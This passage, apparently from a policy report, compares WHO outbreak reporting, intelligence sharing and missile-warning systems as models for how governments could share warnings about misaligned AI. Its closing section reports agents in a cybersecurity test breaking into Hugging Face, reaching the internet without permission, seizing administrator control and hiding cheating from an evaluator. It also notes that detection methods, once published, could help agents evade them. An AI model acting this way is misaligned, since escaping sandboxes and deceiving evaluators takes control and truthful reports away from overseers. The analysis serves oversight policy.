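A state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the four questions is yes. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case requires notification regardless of the answers. For Ebola, officials must always work through the questions. The fourth question awkwardly makes an outbreak notifiable partly because news of it will be expensive.

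The focal point then has 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO, under the amended Article 6 as the Council of the EU reproduces it. It must also report any health measures the state has taken in response. Together, the limits for assessment and notification allow three days after a report reaches the capital. But the Regulations don't set a number of hours for the earlier steps, and the process can't start until a doctor suspects something unusual.

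WHO staff search news articles and other unofficial sources around the clock, so WHO does not have to wait for a government to report an event. In 2025 they screened 224,000 pieces of information, official and unofficial, and identified 116 major events, according to WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026). Seventy of those events needed an immediate response from WHO. When an unofficial report looks serious, WHO asks the state concerned to verify it, and the state must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the state then declines WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the risk is great enough, WHO may tell other governments what it knows. WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's permission.

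The alarm is a declaration that an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General makes this decision after consulting the affected state and an Emergency Committee of outside experts, neither of which can veto it. This process is quicker than a vote of the IAEA's Board, but it relies heavily on one official's judgement.

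The declaration comes with temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers or tracing contacts. These are non-binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A state can go further than WHO recommends, but if it turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than a day, it must give WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider, but the state faces no penalty for refusing.

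### The 2024 amendments

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. States did not have to ratify them, because amendments bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline (South Centre, 2025). The United States and a few other countries rejected the 2024 amendments.

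The best-known change is a second, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes it as a signal that encourages countries to take protective measures. To qualify, an event must already be an international emergency and must come from a communicable disease. The disease must also have done the following, or be at high risk of doing so:

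- spread widely to and within several states
- exceeded what their health systems can handle
- caused substantial social or economic disruption

Finally, the event must require rapid international action by whole governments, not only health ministries. Declaring a pandemic emergency gives WHO no power to order a lockdown or close a border.

There is a good case for a second level. Under the old rules, WHO used the same words for COVID-19 as for polio, an international emergency since 2014 that most governments could safely leave to others. But governments may start to treat the lower level as a mild warning.

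The other amendments deal mainly with capacity. Each state must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and a new financing mechanism is meant to help poorer countries pay for surveillance and laboratories. A committee of member states reviews progress but cannot impose penalties. A government that reports an outbreak still gets no compensation for the trade it loses.

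### Why a state may hide an outbreak

The state that reports bears most of the losses, while other states get most of the benefit of the warning. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government announced it promptly. Within days the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its good science.

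Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan analysed this problem in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011). They model a game between a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and trading partners who react to what it discloses. In a much simplified version, the government reports if

*R* − *H* < *p*(*R* + *F*) + (1 − *p*)*S*

The left side is the cost of reporting, where *R* is the trade and travel lost after a report and *H* is the value of the medical help that the report brings. The right side is the expected cost of not reporting. The news gets out anyway with probability *p*, and the government then loses *R* plus *F*, the extra cost of having hidden it. If the news doesn't get out, the government still loses *S*, because partners who suspect an outbreak may cut back trade without waiting for a report.

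Suppose *R* is 10, *H* and *F* are each 2, *S* is 1, and *p* is 30 per cent. Reporting costs 8. Silence costs 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 1 = 4.3, so the government stays silent. Three changes would each be enough to reverse this:

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.3 |
| The chance of discovery rises to 70 per cent | 8 | 8.7 |
| Losses from mere suspicion rise to 7 | 8 | 8.5 |
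| Losses after a report fall to 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

WHO's searches of the news therefore both find outbreaks and give governments a reason to report first. Its standing advice against travel bans is meant to lower *R*. The third row of the table corresponds to one of Malani and Laxminarayan's less obvious results, that not all sanctions discourage reporting. If trading partners already punish a country on suspicion, an honest report does it little further harm.

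They also found that better tests may not lead to more disclosure. Partners partly discount reports from a country with poor tests and respond mildly, but if the tests are excellent, they fully believe the reports and cut off more trade, so the government has more to lose by reporting. Similarly, an AI developer whose logs prove that its own model broke into a foreign bank could have more to fear from reporting than one with only a vague suspicion.

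The inequality leaves out the harm an outbreak does at home, which grows while a government delays and which foreign help might reduce. It also treats the government as a single decision-maker, although the first person to have the evidence is often a local official who fears a superior far more than foreign trade restrictions.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reconstructed the main steps at the start of the pandemic in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021).

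| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, which soon leak online |
| 31 December | WHO picks up the news from open sources; Wuhan publishes a bulletin that reports 27 cases |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China replies with details of 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO informs all states and publishes its first outbreak notice |
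| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first known case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and cannot agree whether to advise an emergency |
| 30 January | The Director-General declares an emergency |

The model fits the last days of December fairly well. Doctors in Wuhan had been treating unexplained pneumonia for weeks, and WHO had heard nothing. Once the notices leaked, *p* was close to 100 per cent, and a public bulletin followed within about a day. China took two days to reply to WHO, although the Regulations allow one. Confusion could also explain this sequence, since hospitals see a lot of pneumonia in winter and someone has to notice that some of it is new. The timeline also does not show how much the national government knew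 before the leak. If local officials kept the news from Beijing, the trade losses in the model had little to do with the delay in reporting.

The model does not cover what happened next. By 5 January 2020 every government had a warning, and by 20 January they all knew that the virus was contagious. The Panel thought the Director-General could have declared an emergency by 22 January, eight days before he did. But it also called February a lost month, because most countries waited instead of preparing. Some did act at once, though not as WHO had advised. On 31 January, for example, the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China.

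So even if China had reported in mid-December, governments might have wasted much of the extra time. The Panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice, but the 2024 amendments gave WHO neither power.

### Hantavirus on a cruise ship

Two outbreaks in the spring of 2026 tested the amended Regulations within two weeks of each other. The first was on the MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship that left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April. A passenger fell ill on 6 April and died on board five days later, and nobody tested him for infection. A woman who had been in close contact with him went ashore at Saint Helena on 24 April and died two days later in Johannesburg. A third passenger, evacuated to South Africa, tested negative for a wide range of respiratory infections before a laboratory there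 found on 2 May that he had hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. WHO (2026) describes each case in detail.

The United Kingdom's focal point notified WHO the same day. WHO alerted focal points around the world and contacted 12 countries whose nationals had left the ship at Saint Helena. This led directly to the discovery of a case in Zurich on 6 May. Argentina's focal point sent the passenger and crew lists to the countries those on board came from. On 4 May the ship was off Cabo Verde with 147 people of 23 nationalities still on board. A WHO officer and three other specialists boarded there, examined everyone and confined the passengers to their cabins.

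Health authorities eventually followed up contacts in 33 countries and overseas territories. By 2 July, WHO (2026) had counted 13 cases, all in people who had been on the ship, and three of them had died. By then, 317 high-risk contacts had completed quarantine and 336 lower-risk contacts had monitored their own health. The 42-day follow-up period had passed with no further spread.

WHO presented this as proof that the system works, and the response after 2 May did work well. Before that it was slow. Twenty-six days passed between the first symptoms and the diagnosis, and in that time passengers left the ship and boarded planes. The outbreak probably stayed manageable because Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to pass between people, usually needs close and prolonged contact to spread. Cruise lines also know the name of everyone on board, which makes contacts much easier to find.

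Reporting was also easy for the United Kingdom. It had little trade or tourism to lose, because the ship was Dutch and the first two patients had been travelling in South America. In the model's terms, the United Kingdom's *R* was close to zero.

### Ebola in Ituri

The second outbreak was in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) where armed groups are fighting the government. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area, where four health workers had died within four days. On 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed that it was Ebola, and the government declared an outbreak. There were already 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths (WHO 2026). According to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), the outbreak was five times as large as the 2014 West African epidemic was when officials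 announced it.

Officials had looked for Ebola earlier. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, the head of the national laboratory, told Michigan Public (2026) that laboratory staff tested the first samples on 30 April. They used GeneXpert, an automated machine that the DRC relies on for most of its Ebola surveillance. Those samples tested negative, as did further samples in May.

The GeneXpert machine was working as designed. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that its test detects only the species of Ebola that has caused most past epidemics. The Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species known from two earlier outbreaks in 2007 and 2012, caused this one. The laboratories could not switch to another test on the machine because GeneXpert accepts only its manufacturer's kits, and the manufacturer had none for Bundibugyo. They had to send samples through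 a conflict zone to Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away.

The length of the delay is uncertain. WHO's outbreak notice refers to a four-week gap, but it dates the first symptoms to 25 April and the laboratory result to 14 May, only 19 days apart. The true gap was probably longer than either figure. According to Think Global Health, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the first case occurred around 1 April, and the Red Cross believed that three of its workers who died had been exposed in late March. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) reports that a genetic analysis also suggests at least a month and a half of spread.

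They also describe four earlier warnings that their own disease-tracking programme had picked up in the region.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Signal | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | North Kivu, DRC | One suspected Ebola case | Never made public |
| 10 March | Kasaï, DRC | One death, several others with symptoms | Negative for Ebola, according to unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Burundi, near the DRC border | 35 cases, five deaths | Negative for more than 200 pathogens |
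| 22 April | South Sudan | Three suspected cases of haemorrhagic fever | Negative for Ebola and three other viruses |

Investigators looked into each cluster, tests for known diseases came back negative, and nobody has published an explanation. Bhadelia and colleagues complain that a negative test tended to end the inquiry, even though it had ruled out only certain causes. They do not claim that these were early cases of the epidemic. Kasaï is far from Ituri, and such clusters are common in the region and usually turn out to have a familiar cause.

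Concealment explains little of this delay, because the DRC could not report what it had not yet identified. It tested for Ebola and announced the outbreak the same day the right test came back positive. A shared detector for misaligned AI could easily have the same weakness. If most members monitor for misbehaving agents with the same commercial tool, and that tool detects only behaviour its makers have seen before, they could all report in good faith that they have found nothing.

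Some critics blame WHO for waiting ten days after the alert of 5 May to announce it publicly. WHO wanted laboratory confirmation first, which avoids false alarms, but confirmation was slow because the disease was unusual. WHO would have done better to follow the test-ban network's practice of issuing a rough result and correcting it later. It could have announced that an unexplained illness was killing health workers.

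WHO acted quickly once the result was in. The Director-General declared an emergency on 17 May (WHO's notice dates the decision to 16 May), before the Emergency Committee had met. The committee met on 19 May, and its recommendations came out on 22 May, according to WHO (2026).

### Travel bans against WHO's advice

WHO advised every country not to close its borders or restrict travel and trade. It argued that such measures come from fear, have no scientific basis and push people towards informal crossings where nobody screens them. They also make it harder to get staff and supplies to the outbreak.

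The United States, which had by then left WHO, is the clearest case of a government ignoring this advice. allAfrica's *WHO Defends Uganda's Early End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports that in August the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, criticised the United States for keeping restrictions on Uganda after the country had contained the virus. Uganda had confirmed its first case on 15 May and announced it the same day. The next government with an outbreak to report may remember that Uganda's openness and effective response did not get the restrictions lifted.

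The US government did have some reason for caution. Uganda shares a long border with the DRC, where the epidemic was still growing, and most of Uganda's patients had come across that border. A ban may also be popular with voters whether or not it works, and because the Regulations provide no penalty, WHO can only argue against it.

### Why Uganda stopped the virus and the DRC did not

Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. According to WHO and Africa CDC, 15 patients had caught the virus in the DRC, and five were contacts or health workers infected in Uganda. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in August, states that Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July. Cases in the DRC had passed 5,600 by late August, according to KSL's *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Uganda is over*, and 11,000 by mid-November. Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000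 in DR Congo* (2026) reports that more than 6,000 people there had died by the end of November.

| | Hantavirus, MV Hondius | Ebola, DRC | Ebola, Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient | Ill on 6 April | Ill on 24 April, probably others earlier | Admitted to hospital on 11 May |
| Laboratory confirmation | 2 May | 15 May | 15 May |
| Time between the two | 26 days | At least 21 days | 4 days |
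| Cases known at about that time | 7, including suspected cases | 246 suspected | 1 |
| Outcome | 13 cases, 3 deaths | More than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by mid-November | 20 cases, 2 deaths |

There is no licensed vaccine for Bundibugyo virus. Neither country had one, so the lack of a vaccine cannot explain the difference between them, but it may explain a good deal of the epidemic's overall size. The DRC's previous large epidemic, from 2018 to 2020, hit the same region during similar fighting, but health workers then had a vaccine that worked against the virus causing it. Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* reports 3,481 infections in that epidemic, less than a third of the number in the first six months of this one. The comparison is loose because the two epidemics also differed in how early officials detected them and how much foreign aid was available.

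Conflict explains more of the difference. Uganda could trace and isolate contacts across its territory. In the DRC, fighting has kept health teams out of some communities, and on 29 November a crowd attacked a clinic in Beni after Ebola workers had visited, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). About two-thirds of confirmed deaths have occurred outside treatment centres, so those patients were probably infecting their families until they died. But in a joint statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), UN agencies and their partners report that most of the early epicentres, including Mongbwalu, are under control, so conflict has evidently not made control impossible there. They also mention late pay for health workers, which has slowed the response and which a better-funded government could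 have avoided.

The late warning hurt the DRC far more than Uganda. Think Global Health notes that the count of confirmed and suspected cases doubled in the ten days after the announcement. If the virus had been spreading at that rate all along, the 246 suspected cases of 15 May would have been about 57 three weeks earlier and about 13 six weeks earlier. A small team can trace the contacts of 13 people. These estimates probably overstate the benefit of an earlier warning, because part of the doubling came from health workers finding existing cases. But even if cases had doubled every three weeks, there would have been only about 60 six weeks earlier.

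The common alarm came at least three weeks late for the country where the epidemic began, but in time for its neighbours. The conflict was one reason for the delay, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated. WHO notes that the conflict restricted surveillance teams and made it harder to transport samples. The delay and the conflict mattered much less in Uganda, which learned what the disease was when it knew of only one case. Kenya and Nigeria, which have also had imported cases, knew what to look for too.

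## Sharing secret warnings between allies and rivals

The CTBTO and WHO send the same warning to every member. Intelligence services can rarely do this, because a warning may reveal how they learned of the threat. A spy who learns that his phone is tapped, for example, will stop using it. Intelligence services therefore share warnings with a few chosen partners, usually with no common organisation to collect the reports or decide what they mean.

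Intelligence services share secrets because no service can collect enough on its own, as the British Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *International Partnerships* (2023) explains. Some of the evidence about a misbehaving AI system would also be secret, and governments would have to share it in much the same way.

### The UKUSA agreement

The closest partnership of this kind began on 5 March 1946, when the United States and the United Kingdom signed an agreement, now called UKUSA, on intercepting and decoding foreign communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) dates Australia's formal agreement to 1956 and describes the pact as a tightly held secret for two decades.

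NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (2010), a set of declassified papers, includes a revised text that American and British officials informally agreed in October 1956. Its main rules were these:

- Each side sends the other its intercepted messages, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request".
- A side that wants to keep back any of this product needs the other's agreement.
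- A side can withhold a method or technique without agreement, but it must tell the other and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance.
- Neither side deals with a third country on the subject unless the other agrees.
- Neither gives the information to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other has consented.
- Either side can end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

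The third rule would suit AI developers. A company that won't explain how it caught its own model misbehaving could at least say that it is withholding the method, so that other governments know their information is incomplete.

Each party to the agreement posted liaison officers to the other's agencies, where they could normally enter any section that produced intelligence. Secure lines connected the two sides. The agreement created no joint headquarters, and each government drew its own conclusions from the intelligence.

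A Wikipedia article, also titled *UKUSA Agreement*, reports that each of the five now takes the lead in a different part of the world, though the exact assignments are classified. In the 1950s papers, however, an appendix on codebreaking calls it undesirable and impracticable, as a main principle, to make one side solely responsible for a major task. The agencies would tell each other about duplicated work and keep exchanging the raw messages, so either could check the other's work on them. A group of states monitoring AI would also have to choose whether to divide the work. If each state watched only its own developers, monitoring would take fewer resources, but each would have to rely on the others' reports.

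### Who controls a shared secret

Under *originator control*, whoever obtained a piece of intelligence decides who else may have it. In the 1956 text, the Americans and British agreed not to pass each other's reports even to Canada, Australia or New Zealand without consent.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Application of Dissemination Controls* sets out a strict version that US agencies apply among themselves. An agency that receives a report marked with this control can circulate it internally, but needs the originator's permission to send it further or to take any investigative, operational or legal action based on it. The originator has three days to review a request to send the report further, or about a week if it justifies the delay, but only 24 hours if the matter is urgent. An emergency procedure applies when lives are in imminent danger and an answer is needed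 in under eight hours.

If governments shared AI warnings on these terms, a ministry could know which accounts a group of agents was using but still have to ask another country before freezing them. Even a reply within a day, which is quick for a foreign ministry, could come too late, because agents can move to new accounts in minutes.

The control also reduces how widely warnings are shared. A 2006 NSA staff newsletter, reproduced in The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018), reported that dissemination of counterterrorism intelligence rose by 75 per cent after staff began avoiding the ORCON marking. That doesn't prove the marking had been unnecessary, since staff may have removed it first from the reports whose sources needed the least protection.

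Agencies can avoid much of the need to ask permission to share a report by writing two versions of it. The full version explains the source. A sanitised version, which recipients may pass on, appears below a dividing line called a *tearline*. It might state only that a certain group plans to attack a certain port this week. Under the 1956 papers, staff with no secure line could already send some urgent intelligence uncoded, if possible as an order worded so that nobody could trace it to an intercepted message.

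A government that receives a sanitised warning, without the underlying evidence, has to judge it by how much it trusts the sender. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up and whom the CIA had not been able to question. In early 2022 the United States announced that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but published little of its evidence. French and German officials doubted the warning, which proved correct. A government that saw only the two conclusions could not have told which was sound.

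### The disclosure dilemma

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) analyses why states with evidence of a violation often keep quiet. Revealing the evidence makes others more likely to act, but it also exposes the state's sources and methods. A satellite photograph, for example, shows an adversary how much detail the satellite can capture.

A simple inequality captures the choice. A state gains by sharing if

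*aB* > *rC*

Here *a* is how much sharing raises the chance that others act, and *B* is what their action is worth to the state. On the other side, *r* is the chance that the target works out the source, and *C* is the cost of losing it. Suppose *B* is 10 and *C* is 20, with invented values for the rest:

| Way of sharing | *a* | *r* | Expected gain (*aB*) | Expected loss (*rC*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
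| Publish the evidence | 80% | 60% | 8 | 12 |
| Publish only the conclusion | 10% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Show the evidence to a confidential international body | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2 |

Only the last option, the remedy Carnegie and Carson propose, is worth taking. A body that can keep secrets examines the evidence and acts on it without circulating it widely. The advantage is fragile, because the expected loss would equal the gain if leaks from the body raised *r* to 25 per cent.

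Carnegie and Carson tested the idea on the IAEA, using new data on the intelligence that states had disclosed and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states gave it more, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The theory predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to interpret, because nobody can count those still hidden, and states may have built fewer or concealed them better. Other things also changed in the 1990s. The Cold War had ended, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had alarmed governments, and the Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access.

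Carnegie and Carson also see two drawbacks to their remedy. It conflicts with the openness that international bodies are supposed to stand for, and it gives the states that supply intelligence a subtle influence over the body. Such a state can report its enemies' violations and leave out its friends'. With AI, the few countries that have both advanced developers and large intelligence services would have most of this influence.

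Even a state with no source to protect may prefer not to publicise a violation. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken the rules it is meant to uphold, because it reveals how common cheating is and makes other states see each violation as more dangerous. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. Similarly, if developers learned that most of their competitors had hidden control incidents, they might see less reason to report their own.

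Intelligence services sometimes build a common centre when the threat is narrow enough. The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners* describes Operation Gallant Phoenix, a fusion centre in Jordan where more than twenty countries have shared intelligence on foreign fighters and other violent extremists since 2013. Members pass what they learn to their police at home. All the members want to catch these extremists, and few have any reason to hide them. The same may not be true of a runaway AI system that belongs to a national champion.

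### Three automatic warning systems

Officials don't have time to work through the disclosure dilemma when a warning has to arrive within minutes, so they have to decide in advance which data they may share. Three arrangements have tried this, among partners who trust each other to very different degrees.

| | North Korean missile warning | EU cyber hubs | Joint Data Exchange Center |
|---|---|---|---|
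| Members | United States, Japan, South Korea | EU states that choose to join | United States, Russia |
| Data | Missile tracks, including where a missile took off and will probably land | Signs of attacks, software weaknesses, attackers' methods | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets |
| Speed | Real time | Prompt, with no fixed number of hours | Near real time, as planned |
| Who responds | Each country, with its own alerts and interceptors | National authorities, which can ask for EU help | Each country alone |
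| Status | Active since December 2023 | Law in force since February 2025 | Agreed in 2000, never opened |

**North Korean missiles.** A North Korean missile can reach Japan in about ten minutes. On 19 December 2023, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced that they had fully activated a system for sharing missile-warning data in real time, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2023). Defense One's *Missile-defense platform shows warming relations between Japan, S. Korea* (2023) reported that US Indo-Pacific Command led the work. Each country benefits from the others' data because radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. South Korean radars are well placed to track a missile as it climbs, and Japanese radars as it comes down in the sea between the two countries.

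The data are valuable, and sharing them reveals fairly little. Everyone knows that the three countries have radars pointed at North Korea, and an outsider can learn little about how the radars work from a missile's track. Still, Japan and South Korea have a difficult history. In 2019, during a dispute that grew out of Japan's colonial rule, South Korea announced that it would end an intelligence agreement with Japan, then reversed the decision hours before the agreement was due to lapse.

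**Cyber hubs.** The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act (*Regulation (EU) 2025/38*, 2025) sets up a network to detect cyber threats. According to the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, national and cross-border hubs will analyse data, partly with AI, and share warnings with authorities in other countries. Joining is voluntary. UKTIN's *National Cyber Hubs* explains that each participating state names a single national hub, which stays under that state's authority and collects information from companies and public bodies. Three or more states can then link their hubs into a cross-border one.

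This is the closest existing model for sharing evidence of misaligned AI activity, because an agent that breaks into a company leaves the kind of traces the hubs look for. It is slower than missile warning, partly because the data need more interpretation. Unlike a missile's radar track, a strange login might have several explanations, such as an attack, a misconfigured program or an employee logging in on holiday. EU governments can also withhold anything whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests, so they may leave out the most serious cases.

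In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and for a few minutes Russia's leaders had to consider whether it was a nuclear missile. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the crews. In 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, which was meant to prevent a missile launch in response to a false warning (The White House, *Memorandum of Agreement*, 2000). The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (The American Presidency Project, 2000) provides for an uninterrupted exchange of information on launches.

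The plan also dealt with the disclosure dilemma. Each country would send its data without naming the source and could make some of it less precise, according to a brief item by Cole (2000) in *Strategic Weapons*. A trial had already gone well over the New Year of 2000, when Russian officers sat with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused false alarms.

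The permanent centre then stalled over issues that included who would pay and who would be liable for damage, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. These problems seem minor compared with an accidental nuclear war, and they may have been partly an excuse, since relations between the two countries were worsening. But governments can also postpone a safety measure for years because nothing has gone wrong yet.

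Trust would have remained a problem even if the building had opened. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Poland, Norway and Turkey to Share Early Warning Radar Data with Russia*, the Russian commentator Pavel Felgenhauer expects Russian officers to suspect that radar data from Poland had been planted. They would have some reason to, because an attacking country would also send data showing no attack. Reassurance from a rival is therefore worth little unless the recipient can check it. But a country that reports its own company's runaway agent is easier to believe, because it is giving evidence against itself. The AI incident line between Washington and Beijing would be most useful for reports like this.

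### When a partner stops sharing

The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelenskyy quarrelled publicly at the White House. Sharing resumed about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine had used the intelligence to anticipate Russian missile strikes and to find targets. The United States reportedly also told allies not to pass American intelligence on to Kyiv, as it was entitled to do under originator control.

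This episode weakens one of the premises behind shared early warning, that most of the coercive power lies in the response. The United States put pressure on a country at war by withholding intelligence. A state that supplied most of the data to a shared AI detector could put similar pressure on any member that had come to rely on it.

The interruptions reported in late 2025 arose instead from partners' concerns about US conduct. In October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with Washington, citing human rights and the politicisation of intelligence. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because British officials thought that US attacks on such boats were illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the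 report false. The Cipher Brief adds that Colombia's president halted all intelligence sharing with the United States over US counter-drug policy, though his ministers soon indicated that some cooperation would continue.

In the British and Colombian cases, the partner objected to how the United States was responding to the threat. So detection and response are not fully separate, even when each state decides for itself how to respond. If one country answered an AI warning by attacking a data centre abroad, the others might hesitate to send it the next warning.

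The strain continued in 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) finds that allies are reassessing their dependence on American intelligence and moving towards more autonomy. Intelligence Online's *US Congress pushes for more Indo-Pacific intelligence sharing* (2026) reports that in June members of Congress were trying to protect cooperation with the Five Eyes and Japan. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites eight current and former officials and other people briefed on the matter, who said that within the US government, intelligence sharing with Congress and between federal agencies had also slowed and at times stopped.

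Much of this evidence comes from anonymous officials and critics of the administration, and intelligence services seldom confirm what they share. Cooperation has not collapsed, either. The Cipher Brief notes that in the summer of 2025 the CIA described helping Germany foil a Russian plot to kill the head of an arms company and helping Austria stop a plan allegedly inspired by the Islamic State. But even a short interruption in sharing would matter for AI, because an incident could begin and end within a week.

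Allies could also lose the tools they need to understand a warning. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* reports that the Trump administration cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic, before reversing the decision. An ally's national fusion centre that used one of these models to sort through logs would have lost access immediately.

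### Which AI evidence would have to stay secret

Some evidence about AI systems is as sensitive as an intercepted phone call, but much of it isn't.

| Evidence | Harm if it became public | How governments could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | Rivals or criminals could copy the model | Leave them with the developer; share the findings of people who examine them there |
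| A software flaw that an agent exploited and nobody has fixed | Others could exploit it too | Tell the software's maker and key defenders at once, and everyone after the fix |
| Intercepts, or an informant inside a laboratory | The source is lost, and a person may be in danger | Give close allies the conclusion, and look for other evidence that can travel further |
| Exact methods for detecting misbehaving agents | Developers or agents could learn to evade them | Share them with a small group and publish only the results |
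| Stolen accounts, network addresses and suspicious files | Usually little, once investigators have removed personal data | Send them to all members automatically |
| An account of what the agent did and how people stopped it | Embarrassment, lawsuits, a lower share price | Publish it after containment |

These secrets stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A software flaw may be safe to discuss within weeks, while an informant may need protection for life. Agreed expiry dates would keep old restrictions from piling up. The American rule on originator control requires agencies to decide on the marking case by case, and bars them from using it where another marking would protect the information well enough. Developers would need a similar limit, or they could label every awkward incident a trade secret.

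Deciding whether to publish detection methods is harder for AI than for ordinary crime, because agents with internet access can read public warnings and developers train later models on public text. A detailed description of a trap for misbehaving agents could therefore help future agents avoid it. How much it would help is uncertain, and keeping a method secret prevents outside researchers from finding its faults.

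When a source needs protection, a tip can still lead investigators to evidence they can show to others, as it did for the IAEA at Turquzabad. If an intercept pointed to a cloud provider, the provider could search its records and report what it found without mentioning the intercept.

In the invented incident, the clue that connected countries A, B and C was the encoded text in a public code library. The fusion centre could have sent it to every government within minutes without asking permission. The developer in A might reasonably have refused to hand over its logs, but it could have reported immediately that an hour of them was missing.

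## What can be seen of misaligned AI activity, and who sees it

An AI agent that breaks into a company's network leaves its traces in computer records that belong to particular organisations, whereas a nuclear explosion shakes the ground in neighbouring countries and an infected traveller carries the virus to whichever hospital treats her. The developer has a log of the agent's actions, a cloud provider has a bill for the machines the agent rented, and the company has a list of logins. Pooling information can help governments only if these organisations notice signs of the agent's activity and do not all notice the same ones.

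| Observer | What it can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full logs of their own agents, often with the model's written reasoning; internal tests | Events buried among billions of runs; copies of their models that others run |
| Cloud and network operators | Computing use, payments, traffic between machines | What a program is for; anything on privately owned machines |
| Victims | Logins, opened files, changes to their own systems | Which model was behind an intrusion, and whether a person sent it |
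| Government evaluators | A model's behaviour in controlled tests | Models that developers never submit; conduct in ordinary use |
| Open-source investigators | Whatever agents leave on public web pages; conversations that users publish | Anything behind a login; who was running the agent |

### The developer's logs

Developers have by far the best evidence. They can read every action an agent took and often its *chain of thought*, the notes a model writes to itself while it works through a task. In a technical report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI describes models that tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator and discussed the deception openly in these notes. Victims and cloud providers would not have seen the notes.

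Someone still has to read the logs and act on them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity test. The report lists several earlier signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that the test could continue.
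- On 5 July, a second alert led staff to evidence that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July.

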